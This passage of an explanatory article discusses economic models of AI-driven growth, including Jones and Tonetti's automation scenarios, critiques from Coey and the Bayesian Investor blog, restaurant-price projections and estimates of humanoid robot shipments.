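In both scenarios, automation helps people find new ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation. Both also assume that tasks are poor substitutes for each other, as in the kitchen where extra order-taking could not make up for a shortage of cooking. Growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last essential tasks. If machines became infinitely good at 95 per cent of tasks but never managed the rest, output would rise to about 3.6 times its original level. After that, it could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5 per cent.

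In the first scenario, the relative price of restaurant meals seems likely to keep rising. If it continues to rise by 0.6 per cent a year, a $20 meal would cost about $27 in today's money by 2075. In the second scenario, meals might become more expensive before they become cheaper, because the economy would grow quickly for years while kitchens still needed people.

Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the ChatGPT exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. But the critics mostly object to using the past as a guide at all.

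Coey wrote *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) in response to an earlier draft. He calls the measurement of past growth very reasonable, but finds nothing in the model that is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real inventors would work on the bottlenecks because that pays most. The model has no digital workers, which companies could add far faster than people can raise and train human ones, and it doesn't allow AI to improve AI directly. Within each task, machines and people only replace each other, although a better tool often makes the person using it more productive.

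For decades, inventors have had good reason to try to automate kitchen work, yet restaurants' productivity has grown slowly. To change that, AI would have to make inventing much easier, which is possible. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

The Bayesian Investor blog goes further and expects economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario that Jones presented. Nearly all of the disagreement is about robots. The blog predicts that they will match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade, and interprets Jones's slower scenario as putting this in the 2040s or later. It argues that once robots can do the essential jobs, how badly other tasks substitute for human work will no longer matter, and the next limits will be things like energy. The blog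 also objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

Apple's tests with a robot arm partly support the blog's claim about software. The blog's claim that only "relatively ordinary hardware engineering" remains is harder to accept, because the most dexterous robot hands wear out within three months and nobody has shown a robot that can run a restaurant kitchen for a week.

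Building enough robots would take time too. Doing 80 per cent of American restaurant work would need about 3.2 million robots, each working 4,000 hours a year. If annual shipments of humanoids doubled each year from their current level of roughly 44,000, the total shipped would pass 3.2 million in 2032. If shipments kept growing fourfold each year, as they nearly did over the past year, the total would pass that number in 2029. Both dates assume that every robot goes to an American restaurant and that none wears out before then.
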